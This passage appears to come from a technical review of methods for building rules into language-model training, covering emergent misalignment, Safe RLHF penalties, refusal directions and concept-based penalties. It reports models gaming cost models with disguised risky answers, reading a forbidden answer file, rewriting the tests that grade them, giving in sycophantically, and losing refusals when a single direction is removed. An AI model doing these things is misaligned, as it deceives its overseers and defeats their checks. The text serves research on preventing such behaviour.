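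### Narrow data and broad misconduct

In emergent misalignment, the training data do contain bad behavior, but the model learns a much broader range of it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Filtering out the insecure code would prevent this, but the developer would have to think to look for it, because a filter for hostile or deceptive language would have passed every example.

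Later work traced the change to features that the models had before fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after such training. One feature that became more active usually responded to text about morally dubious characters. Steering the original model towards this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned model away from it reduced them. On this account, a malicious character could explain why an assistant hands over insecure code without warning, and gradient descent can easily fit the data by strengthening that character. This would also affect the model's answers on other subjects.

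Even benign data can have broad effects. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that became more willing to answer harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers. The fine-tuned model's activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but they had shifted along a direction associated with complying, so the model still represented harm but relied on that representation less. They attribute the shift to the cumulative effect of all the examples, though some contribute more than others, and report that scoring each example along the compliance direction identifies the riskier ones. Scoring individual examples can therefore work when the signal is uneven across them, which was apparently not the case in OLMo 3.

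### Changing the context of the data

Betley and colleagues also trained models on conversations in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. These models did not become broadly misaligned. The request was a reason for the assistant to write flawed code, so the models could fit the data without a change in the assistant's character.

In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the training data but adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Suppose a training answer contains an unwanted feature that the model would produce with probability p. The gradient of the log loss on that choice is proportional to 1 − p. If the instruction raises p from 0.05 to 0.9, this factor falls from 0.95 to 0.1. Training then reinforces the feature less, and the model can still learn whatever else the answer teaches.

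Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers in capitalised Spanish, with an instruction to always speak Spanish. When the instruction was removed after training, the model answered in English but still in capitals. The technique also reduced emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, trained models on code that passed only the tests provided, with prompts that asked for such code. The models learned less of the cheating and kept most of the useful skill. As with conditional training, the behaviour may return if a user's prompt resembles the one used in training.

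Inoculation failed to fix sycophancy in OLMo 3. Fel and colleagues found that it reduced sycophancy only by weakening the intended effects of DPO to a matching degree, much as a lower learning rate would. They suspect that the method works only when the data contains some sign of the behaviour for it to explain away.

Inoculation can work even when people can't see the trait in the data. Tan and colleagues also used it to reduce subliminal learning, in which a student model can pick up a fondness for owls from lists of numbers. It may have worked there because an instruction had produced the trait in the teachers, so a similar instruction makes their numbers easier for the student to predict. An experiment by Blank, Ying and colleagues suggests that no such instruction would work this way for the OLMo 3 pairs. They scored each pair by how much a prompt describing sycophancy raised a model's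 probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs produced hardly more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random ones. If the prompt doesn't make the chosen responses more predictable, adding it during training cannot reduce what the model learns from them.

### Inspecting a dataset as a whole

A developer can detect some hidden signals only by comparing many examples. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. These lists still transferred between 40% and 92% of the preference in the 160-million-parameter models, and between 5% and 36% in a second family of models. A developer could find such a skew by comparing the whole dataset with one from an unbiased copy of the teacher. This would not catch every case.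 *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal, so in those models it must have depended on their order.

Yang and colleagues compared whole datasets by measuring how strongly each activated a sycophancy direction in the finished model. In all three model families they studied, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. They caution that a high score doesn't prove a dataset caused the behaviour.

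Both methods require the developer to have a trait or a clean comparison in mind. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a method that recovers a written description of the hidden trait from the data. In one test, the researchers used the same kind of prompt-based score to select 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs. The pairs looked unrelated to sycophancy or misalignment, but training on them increased the targeted trait in five different models. SALVE recovered prompts describing the trait that a developer could have read. However, the researchers had selected those pairs because a prompt could explain them. The sycophancy prompt also explained little about the pairs in OLMo 3.

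## Constraints on outputs written into the loss

A developer can also add a term to the loss that grows when the model's outputs break a rule, without filtering, labelling or rewriting the training data. This only requires a way to score outputs. Unlike the penalties computed from activations, which the next section covers, such a term does not constrain how the network arrives at a permitted output.

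### Penalties and multipliers

*An Analysis under a Unified Formulation of Learning Algorithms with Output Constraints* (Song and Lee, 2024) describes a common approach, which is to minimise L(θ) + λC(θ), where L is the loss on the main task, C measures how badly the outputs break the rule, and λ is the weight given to violations. In reinforcement learning, the developer maximises a reward minus λ times a penalty, which amounts to the same thing.

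Suppose a chatbot can answer every request in one of two ways. A risky answer earns a reward of 1 and a safe one earns 0.6, and at most 10% of answers may be risky. If p is the share of risky answers, the average reward is 0.6 + 0.4p. This rises with p, so the highest average reward within the limit is 0.6 + 0.4×0.1 = 0.64.

With a fixed penalty of λ for each risky answer, training maximises 0.6 + (0.4 − λ)p, where p is the share of answers that are risky. This is a straight line in p, so its highest point is at one end. A penalty below 0.4 makes all the chatbot's answers risky, and a penalty above 0.4 makes them all safe. At 0.4, every value of p scores the same, so no fixed penalty makes the 10% that the developer allowed score higher than every other value.

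A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty that the algorithm adjusts during training. The developer writes the limit into the objective,

0.6 + 0.4p − λ(p − 0.1),

and the algorithm alternates between raising this value by changing the model and lowering it by changing λ. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (the 2026 paper of that name) describes the standard update, which moves λ in the direction of the violation and keeps it at zero or above:

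λ ← max(0, λ + α(p − 0.1)).

The penalty λ rises while more than 10% of answers are risky and falls while fewer are. Suppose α is 0.1 and the chatbot adapts fully to each new penalty. While all answers are risky, λ rises by 0.09 per step. Once it passes 0.4, all answers become safe, and λ falls by 0.01 per step until it drops below 0.4 again. The chatbot ends up giving risky answers on one step in ten, which averages out to the permitted 10%. But the developer has to release the model from a single step, whose answers are either all risky or all safe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to multipliers in general, arguing that the guarantee holds only on average over training and that nobody can average the parameters of a large model.

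Real training is less abrupt, because developers usually add a KL term that penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, typically its own earlier version. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use the known solution to this problem. If β is the weight on the KL term and r is the reward after any penalty, the best model is

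π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β),

so training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward. In the example, the odds of a risky answer become the original odds times exp((0.4 − λ)/β). The table assumes that half of the reference model's answers are risky and that β is 0.1.

| Penalty λ | Risky answers, no KL term | Risky answers, with KL term |
|---|---|---|
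| 0.30 | 100% | 73% |
| 0.40 | Any share | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 27% |
| 0.62 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 2% |

A fixed penalty can now meet the limit exactly, but the developer has to find the right value, which depends on how often the reference model gives risky answers. If 20% of its answers were risky, the right penalty would be about 0.48. A multiplier adjusts to the right value automatically and, with small enough steps, settles there instead of cycling.

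Pandit and colleagues keep the penalty fixed but apply it only to the excess over the limit. In the example, training then maximises 0.6 + 0.4p − λ·max(0, p − 0.1). Without a KL term, every λ above 0.4 now gives exactly 10% risky answers and a reward of 0.64. They prove that if rewards never exceed R in size, a penalty of at least R/ε keeps the average cost within ε of its limit. With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, a penalty of 100 is enough, though in practice they use a moderate value.

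Penalties on the excess stop acting when the model complies, so violations can return. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, trained small networks to fit noisy data with a curve that must never fall. A penalty and a plain Lagrange multiplier each produced a curve with no violations in only 2 of 100 runs, although the remaining violations were small. Where the curve already rose, the constraint contributed no gradient, so later steps that improved the fit could make it fall again. The paper's method trains a second network, whose outputs cannot be negative, to track the curve's slope, while also pulling the slope towards those outputs. This keeps some gradient after the violations have gone, and all 100 runs satisfied the constraint.

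Song and Lee change the gradients instead of the weight on the constraint penalty. When the constraint's gradient conflicts with the main task's, one of their methods removes the conflicting part from the constraint's gradient. If the task's gradient is (1, 0) and the constraint's is (−2, 3), the constraint's becomes (0, 3). Such projections worked better than fixed or steadily rising weights on their three language tasks.

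### Safe RLHF

Multipliers came to language models with Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward that another network has learned from people's comparisons of answers. Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare answers separately for helpfulness and for harm, and to label each answer safe or unsafe across 14 categories. One network learned a reward from the helpfulness comparisons. Another learned a cost, which was meant to be positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. Training then maximised the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost. The multiplier followed the rule

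ln λₖ₊₁ = ln λₖ + α·λₖ·J_C(θₖ),

where J_C is the amount by which a running average of the cost exceeds the limit. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive.

They applied this to Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, in three rounds. From the second round, they added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the previous model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. The final model's answers were also more helpful. For comparison, the researchers trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The lowest and highest weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the middle weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the multiplier did.

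This success may depend on the starting model. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) applied Safe RLHF to Llama3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests. Harmful replies became more common on all seven tests, rising from 7.5% to 41.3% on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests. The researchers were promoting a rival method, so they may not have tuned Safe RLHF as carefully. But a limit on average cost does allow harmful replies to become more common. In the worked example, a chatbot that starts with no risky answers can raise its reward from 0.6 to 0.64 by giving as many as the limit permits.

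### What an average can hide

Dai and colleagues first wrote their constraint as C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y the model might give. They replaced this with a limit on the average of C because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the safety of every possible answer.

Two chatbots can score the same on the constraint and still behave very differently. One might give a risky answer 10% of the time on every prompt, while another always gives one on a tenth of prompts and never on the rest. Both give risky answers 10% of the time overall, so both score 0.64. If that tenth contains all the requests about weapons, the second chatbot has no effective rule about weapons.

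Training can even favour this outcome. Suppose a risky answer adds 0.4 to the reward on the weapons prompts but only 0.1 on the others. Spreading the allowance evenly adds 0.1 × (0.1×0.4 + 0.9×0.1) = 0.013 to the average reward, while using it all on the weapons prompts adds 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The model therefore learns to break the rule on the prompts where doing so adds the most reward.

Peng, Guo and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call safety compensation, in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). Costs in Safe RLHF can be negative, so a very safe answer with a cost of −10 can offset a harmful one with a cost of 5, giving an average of −2.5. They started from a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did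 not make the model safer. Training did make it safer when they instead penalised max(C, 0) for each answer, where C is the answer's cost, so that safe answers could no longer offset harmful ones.

They then compared the per-answer penalty with Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B. According to the cost model that had supplied the training signal, 90.6% of answers were safe after Safe RLHF and 96.1% after the per-answer penalty. On a largely different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated 51.2% of answers safe after Safe RLHF and 72.0% after the per-answer penalty. By GPT-4's ratings, neither model came close to obeying the rule on every prompt.

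Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. They sort the costs of the trained model's answers and those of the reference model's answers, compare the two lists rank by rank, and require the trained model's costs to be lower in total by a set amount. A developer can give more weight to the upper ranks, where the worst answers are. In their tests, again judged by the cost model used in training, 93% of answers from Safe RLHF were safe. Five of the seven versions of the new method did better, and the best reached 97%. When GPT-4o-mini compared answers to HarmBench prompts, it rated that best version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of cases, more harmful in 24.9%, and tied in the rest.

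Even this would not distinguish the two chatbots above. Each has a cost of 1 on 10% of its answers and 0 on the rest, so their sorted costs are identical. To tell them apart, the developer has to group answers by prompt or topic, which requires knowing in advance which groups matter.

### When the cost model is wrong

All these methods constrain the output of a cost model, which is only a proxy for harm. Pandit and colleagues report that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords. For example, it rated a reply as unsafe for calling social engineering "dangerous and unethical", even though the reply told the user not to attempt it. They also object to learning costs from comparisons. Five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so training the model to rank one safe answer above another can push the worse one into the unsafe range. They therefore train a classifier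 on safety labels alone. Dai and colleagues had tried using a classifier's output as the cost, and found that it reduced harm much less than their own model, which was trained on both comparisons and safety labels. The two groups used different data, so their results do not show which kind of cost model is better.

Optimisation can greatly increase the share of risky answers that the cost model misses. In the earlier example, half of the reference model's answers are risky, β = 0.1 and λ = 0.62. If 1% of all its answers are risky in a disguised way that the cost model misses, those answers receive no penalty and keep their full reward of 1. Training therefore multiplies their probability relative to safe answers by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55. After training, 45% of the answers are safe, 5% are openly risky and 50% are risky in disguise. The cost model flags only the openly risky 5%, which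 is well within the limit.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the gap between the results of training with a perfect reward and with a proxy grows exponentially with the proxy's error and with 1/β. A heavier KL term therefore limits the damage. If β were 0.4 in the example, with the same penalty, only about 3% of answers would be risky in disguise, but many more would be openly risky. Averaging several reward models also helps if their errors are independent, but not if they all miss the same disguise.

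### Layers that guarantee a constraint

A developer can enforce some rules by building them into a network's final layer instead of relying on training. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for rules of the form A(x)y ≤ b(x), where y is the network's output and A and b may depend on the input x. One such rule is a speed limit that drops when a robot nears an obstacle. An ordinary network first produces a candidate output. If the candidate satisfies the rule, the final layer passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the layer projects it onto the boundaries of the permitted region, singly and in combination, discards the results that still break the rule, and returns the closest one left. A second trained network helps choose among points on the same boundary. As long as some permitted output exists, the result satisfies the rule for every input, including inputs unlike any in training.

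In a simulated task, robots had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. A network trained with a penalty violated 2.6% of the constraints, and one with the new layer violated none. With this guarantee, however, the robot's average score for distance and effort was about twice as bad. When Zhao and colleagues added the projection to a network that had trained without it, the robot got stuck near an obstacle, so the network needs to train together with the layer.

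But the network need not learn the rule. Suppose the speed limit is 1 metre per second and the network outputs 1.4. The layer reduces this to 1, and would do the same to 1.3, so a small change in the network's output does not affect the loss. Training therefore does not push the network's output towards the limit. Without the layer, the robot would drive at 1.4, because the rule is in A and b, which people wrote.

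The same could be done for the résumé screener, whose rule is that swapping the name and pronouns must not move a score by more than one point. A final step could score both versions of each résumé and return the average. If the readout weights are (2, 1) and the swap changes the activation from (3, 5) to (3, 0), the two scores are 11 and 6, and both versions receive 8.5. The outputs then satisfy the rule exactly. The gender coordinate in the activation is as strong as before and its weight is still 1, so editing it in either version would change the result.

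Methods that intervene while a language model generates text are similar in this respect. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost during generation, without changing the model's weights.

For a speed limit, this is a good way to enforce a rule, and arguably better than hoping a network has learned it. But someone has to write the rule as a formula over outputs. Zhao and colleagues caution that the guarantee covers only the constraints people specify, and depends on their model of the system being accurate. No known set of linear inequalities on the next token separates an answer that helps someone build a weapon from one that doesn't. Developers still depend on training for such rules, and on whatever it changes inside the network.

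### What preference training changes inside

An output-based loss can change any weight that affects the answers, while the KL term discourages large changes in the model's output probabilities. Together they may redirect existing computations more often than they remove them, and several studies of trained models support this.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues examined a small language model, GPT-2 medium, before and after DPO had made it less toxic. Each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers reads the running total along one vector and, when active, adds another vector to it. Using a linear probe for toxicity, they found neurons whose added vectors pointed in the toxic direction and made swear words more likely. DPO made these neurons less active by slightly shifting the running total, but left the vectors they add almost unchanged.

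For example, a neuron might have read 2 before DPO and added twice its toxic vector. If DPO shifts the running total so that the neuron reads 0.2, it adds a tenth as much. Multiplying the neuron's reading vector by ten would restore the old value. When Lee and colleagues did this to seven such neurons, the model became about as toxic as it had been before DPO, so DPO had changed its behaviour but left its ability to produce toxic text easy to recover.

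Yang, Sondej and colleagues revised this account of the mechanism in their 2025 paper *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which studied four language models with up to eight billion parameters. They found that the most toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts spread across the feed-forward neurons. Some shifts reduced what the network wrote in the toxic direction, and others increased what it wrote in the opposite direction. The researchers reproduced the effect by editing activations along a toxicity direction, without changing any weights. The evidence still suggests that DPO suppresses toxicity without deleting it, but developers cannot expect to find the constraint in just a few neurons.

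Safety training can also be shallow in another sense, changing mostly the first few tokens of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern by comparing the probabilities that chat models gave to answers to harmful requests with those from versions that had not yet had safety training. A model without safety training became much safer when the researchers started its answer with words such as "I cannot". Starting a safety-trained model's answer with the opening of a harmful one made it much less safe.

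This is what one would expect if training finds the easiest way to lower the loss. Suppose the original model begins only 5% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, but completes the refusal 95% of the time once it has begun. Training that changes only the opening words can raise the share of refusals from about 5% to 95%. The remaining loss is then too small for the model to learn much about what to do in the middle of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues addressed this by training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. The model became considerably more resistant to forced openings, so the shallowness came from the training examples and was not an unavoidable result of training on outputs.

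Refusal is still clearly represented inside the model, if the test is whether the behavior depends on the representation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on a single direction, which they found by taking the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. When they removed this direction from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

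The rule, however, is to refuse *when a request is harmful*, and recognising harm seems to be a separate step. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request and a refusal direction at the end of the formatting tokens that follow it. Steering along the harmfulness direction made the models treat harmless requests as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction made them refuse without changing their judgement of harm. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal mostly intact, which agrees with what DataShield found after ordinary fine-tuning.

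The connection between recognising harm and refusing can therefore be weak, as it may have been in the models trained on warning tags from the start of pretraining. A loss on outputs strengthens this connection only for the kinds of prompt on which training tests it.

### The rule or the grader

In all of this training, the model's reward comes from a grader, such as a cost model, a set of tests or a human judge. Where the grader applies the rule correctly, following the rule and satisfying the grader produce the same outputs, so the loss is the same for both. This is another case of underspecification, in which satisfying the grader is the shortcut. The difference matters when the grader is wrong, as in the earlier example, where the model gets more reward by disguising its answers to satisfy the cost model than by being safe.

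To find out which of the two a model has learned, researchers need cases where the two would lead to different behavior. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, constructed such cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They then taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it chose. Later versions chose the behavior the grader favored more often than earlier ones did.

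Because the versions came from the same run, the comparison is good evidence that the tendency grew during training. However, it measures only behaviour, so it does not locate a representation of the grader inside the network. It also covers only one run of one model. Safety training might have reduced the tendency or only taught the model to please a different grader.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), Van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research set out a mathematical framework for how traits become more common during reinforcement learning. They predict that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

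Suppose training consists of 1,000 episodes. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward in all 1,000, and so can the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. If the episodes are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in only 10 episodes, while the general strategy can still earn it in all 1,000.

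Following the developer's rule is also a general strategy, so more varied training should favour it too wherever the grader is accurate. But if the grader rewards a violation in 20 of the 1,000 episodes, a model that seeks reward scores higher in those 20 than one that follows the rule. More variety would then favour rule-following over local tricks but not over reward-seeking. Researchers could test the prediction by training models with equal compute on narrower and broader sets of environments and giving each model conflicting beliefs about its grader and its users.

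## Auxiliary objectives that act on internal concepts

A model that follows a rule may have different activations from one that only satisfies the grader, even when their outputs match. To use this difference, a developer can find a direction in the model's activation space that represents the concept the rule mentions, then add a loss term that depends on activations along that direction. Fel and colleagues combine several such methods in a framework they call Mechanistic Shaping and test it on image classifiers and on language models with up to 32 billion parameters.

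Fel and colleagues work for Goodfire, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. The Latent Space podcast's notes for an interview with two Goodfire employees call post-training "the first big wedge" and list reward hacking and sycophancy among the behaviours to edit out. Fel and colleagues study both behaviours. They have published their code, and three other groups have tested related methods, mostly with weaker results.

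### From a rule to a penalty

The framework starts from a constrained problem. Let R(θ) be the task loss of a model with weights θ. Let ω(θ) be a number, never negative, that measures through the activations how badly the model breaks the rule. The developer wants the lowest R(θ) for which ω(θ) ≤ ε, where ε is the violation that the rule tolerates. In practice, training minimises

R(θ) + λω(θ).

This has the same form as a penalty on outputs, but the developer computes ω differently, and the computation depends on whether the rule restricts reliance or expression.

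For a rule about reliance, the developer splits the network at one layer. The part below turns an input into an activation z, and the part above turns z into a score s(z). If v is a concept direction of length one, the gradient penalty uses

ν = ⟨∇s(z), v⟩,

which is how fast the score changes as the activation moves along v. The gradient-times-input penalty uses

ν = ⟨∇s(z), v⟩⟨z, v⟩,

which also multiplies by how far the activation already lies along v. In both cases, ω is the average of ν² over the training examples.

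In the toy résumé screener with readout weights (2, 1), the gender direction is (0, 1), so the score rises by 1 for each unit of gender. The gradient penalty is therefore 1 for every applicant. The gradient-times-input penalty is (1×5)² = 25 for an applicant at (3, 5) and 0 for one at (3, 0). Changing the weights to (2, 0) brings both penalties to zero. Gradient-times-input also falls if the earlier layers shrink the first applicant's gender value of 5, so training can reduce this penalty by weakening the gender concept without changing the readout's weight on it.

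The penalty strength needed depends on whether following the rule reduces accuracy. In the earlier screener that scores skill and club membership, a penalty of λb² on the membership weight b, with any λ above zero, selects the solution that ignores membership, because that solution fits the data perfectly. Fel and colleagues prove this for linear readouts on fixed activations. If membership instead carries real information and the task loss is (b − 0.4)², the best b is 0.4/(1 + λ). This is 0.2 when λ = 1 and 0.04 when λ = 9, so a stronger penalty reduces reliance on membership but never fully removes it.

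For a rule about expression, the developer scores what the model writes. A reader, which can be the model itself or a frozen copy, processes the text and gives each token t a concept score qₜ. In reinforcement learning, the developer subtracts a cost from the task reward r:

r′ = r − λ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ρ(qₜ),

where ρ turns the score into a cost and γ, which is at most 1, gives later tokens less weight.

Training can lower this penalty in two ways. Suppose a reply with bomb instructions scores 5. Training can make the reply less likely, or it can leave the reply as likely as before and change the model's activations so that the same words score 1. The developer can remove the direct pressure to change the score of the same words by treating the score as a fixed number when computing the gradient. Scoring with a frozen copy of the model is a stronger safeguard, because training the model cannot change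 the copy's activations.

### Birds on matching backgrounds

Fel and colleagues first tested reliance penalties on images of 2,066 birds pasted onto landscapes, with every landbird on land and every waterbird on water. A classifier could fit this training data perfectly by using the bird, the background or both, so the labels did not indicate which it should use. They used DINOv2, a pretrained image network, and tested it on 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird type and background.

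Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training of the whole network and between 93% and 97.7% with reliance penalties at the last layer, depending on the penalty. Because every test bird appears on both backgrounds, this is fairly direct evidence that the output depended less on the background. The image regions that most influenced the classification also shifted from the scenery to the bird.

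The penalty needed information that the training labels lacked. Fel and colleagues got it from 64 more birds, each shown on both backgrounds. They averaged the difference between each bird's two activations to get the background direction, without using species labels. But a developer with such pairs could also label them and add them to the training set, which would break the correlation without a penalty. The method therefore helps most when contrast examples are easy to make but task labels are scarce.

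### Why the difference of means did better than a probe

When Fel and colleagues froze the image network and trained only the readout, the choice of direction mattered more than the choice of penalty. Using the difference of means as the direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while using the direction of a logistic probe fitted on the same balanced images gave about 80%.

The earlier example of a gender direction (0, 1) and a probe direction (−0.5, 1) helps explain this. Suppose that, within each gender, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5. Moving from one gender to the other shifts the activation by 1 along (0, 1). Scaled to length one, the probe's direction is about (−0.45, 0.89). Along this direction, the shift falls to 0.89, but the variance within each gender falls to 0.6. The squared shift divided by the variance is therefore 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 for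 the probe, compared with 1 for the difference of means. The probe detects gender better because activations within each gender vary less along its direction. A penalty along that direction still lets the readout use much of the actual shift between genders.

In general, if Σ is the covariance of the activations, a least-squares probe points along Σ⁻¹v, where v is the direction in which the concept moves them. The two agree when the activations vary equally in all directions. Fel and colleagues also tested directions between and beyond these two. They chose the direction u that maximises

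R²(u)·V(u)ᵏ,

where R² measures how well the coordinate along u predicts the concept and V is the variance along u. Setting k = 0 gives the least-squares probe, k = 1 gives the difference of means, and a very large k gives the direction of greatest variance, whatever its cause.

Worst-group accuracy was 61% to 63% at k = 0. It rose quickly, stayed high for k between 1 and 2, and then fell as the penalty began to restrict variation unrelated to the background. At k = 1.5, a nonlinear readout did about 1.5 points better than the difference of means. The difference of means is therefore one good choice among several, and a developer can compute it with one subtraction.

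### Sycophancy during preference training

Filtering the preference pairs had barely reduced OLMo 3's sycophancy, so Fel and colleagues kept all the pairs and instead penalised reliance on the sycophancy direction during DPO. Their score s was DPO's preference margin, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The penalty increases the loss when training widens this margin through the sycophancy direction.

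For the run they document most fully, they had the model answer multiple-choice questions before DPO and then challenged its correct answers. The model changed its answer in 2,217 conversations and kept it in 2,489, and they used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the direction. They applied the gradient-times-input penalty after the 17th of the model's 32 blocks and recomputed the direction every 10 steps.

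A method can reduce sycophancy just by making DPO less effective, so the researchers compared each method with DPO at a lower learning rate. For example, if DPO raises a model's benchmark average from 60 to 64 and its rate of giving in from 12% to 32%, a run that learns half as much might end near 62 and 22%. A useful method has to achieve a better tradeoff than this.

The reliance penalty kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO while preserving DPO's gains on six benchmarks. Inoculation prompting, data filtering and penalising individual responses through the reward all lost DPO's benefits roughly in proportion to the sycophancy they prevented. Preventative steering, which adds a constant amount of the sycophancy direction to the activations during training, gave intermediate results.

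The penalty also worked on OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 32 billion, at strengths between 0.1 and 1. The result for the largest model is less certain because DPO had increased its sycophancy less in the first place.

Two of the reliance penalties, replacing the concept's coordinate with another example's and adding random noise to it, had worked on the birds but did not beat a lower learning rate here. All of the penalties have the same optimum for a linear readout on fixed activations, but they are not interchangeable when a developer trains a whole language model.

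To locate the change, the researchers copied blocks from the penalised 7-billion-parameter model into the one trained with ordinary DPO. Copying five consecutive blocks that ended at or just after the penalised layer reproduced about three-quarters of the reduction in sycophancy and barely changed benchmark scores. Copying a single block reproduced up to a fifth of the reduction if the block came from below that layer, and none if it came from above. The penalty thus changed the computation leading up to the penalised layer, and those changes were enough to alter the model's behaviour.

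The direction and the behavioural test both came from multiple-choice questions followed by a challenge, so the experiment does not show whether the penalty would reduce sycophancy about political opinions or personal advice.

### A forbidden file

In reinforcement learning, the task reward can favour breaking a rule. Fel and colleagues built such a case in which the language model Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers into an expression equal to a target. The prompt gave an interval containing the target and told the model not to read target.txt, a file that contained the exact number. A solution found on attempt n earned 0.8 + 0.2/n, and a failure earned nothing.

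The researchers scored each attempt at the task by its strongest activation along a direction for prohibited actions. They found this direction either with a probe on the model's own calls to permitted and forbidden tools, or by taking the difference in mean activations between correct and cheating solutions to unrelated programming tasks. They then standardised the scores within each group of 32 attempts and subtracted 0.4 times the standardised score from the reward. For example, if the model peeks and solves the puzzle on the first try, and the attempt scores two standard deviations above average, the reward is 1 − 0.4×2 = 0.2. If the model solves it without peeking on the second try, and the attempt scores half a standard deviation below average, the reward is 0.9 + 0.4×0.5 = 1.1.

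Ordinary reinforcement learning raised peeking from about 15% of attempts to 100% within ten updates, and solving without peeking fell to zero. A penalty along a random direction made no difference. With the concept penalties, peeking nearly stopped within about ten updates, and by the end the models solved 96% to 98% of puzzles without it. Discarding the attempts that peeked worked in only one of three runs, perhaps because it stops rewarding peeking without penalising it.

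The effect carried over to chess puzzles, where a file named best_move.txt held the answer and the prompt again prohibited reading it. None of the models had trained on chess in this experiment.

| Training on number puzzles | Read the chess file | Solved the chess puzzle without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty scored on the model itself | At most 0.4% | 48–60% |
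| Penalty scored on a separate frozen model | At most 0.4% | 71% |

The transfer suggests training changed something more general than the response to one file name. The models may have learned to respect prohibitions in the prompt, or only to avoid opening files that contain answers. Either would produce the same results on chess, and the researchers did not edit the models' activations to find out which they had learned.

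Two features made the problem easier than many real ones. The target was always the lowest number in the interval, so the model could earn the full reward without opening the file once it learned this pattern. A developer could also identify every violation exactly from a log of the model's actions, and penalize the model directly for opening the file. Penalties on concepts are more useful when logs can't show whether the model broke the rule.

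In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied a case without such an easy alternative. They trained two small language models on medium and hard programming problems and let the models rewrite the tests that graded their code. The models first tried to cheat by rewriting the tests, but failed. They then tried to solve the problems, and went back to rewriting the tests when honest solutions earned too little reward. Wu and Tang confirmed this explanation by limiting how many correct solutions counted towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner the models went back to cheating.

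Wu and Tang found a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. In one pair, a worker either raises a score by closing support tickets without fixing the problems, or fixes them properly. This direction tracked the rewriting of tests much more closely than did directions for deception or for awareness of being evaluated. The wording of a rule may therefore be a poor guide to the concept a developer should penalise, since rewriting a test could easily count as deception.

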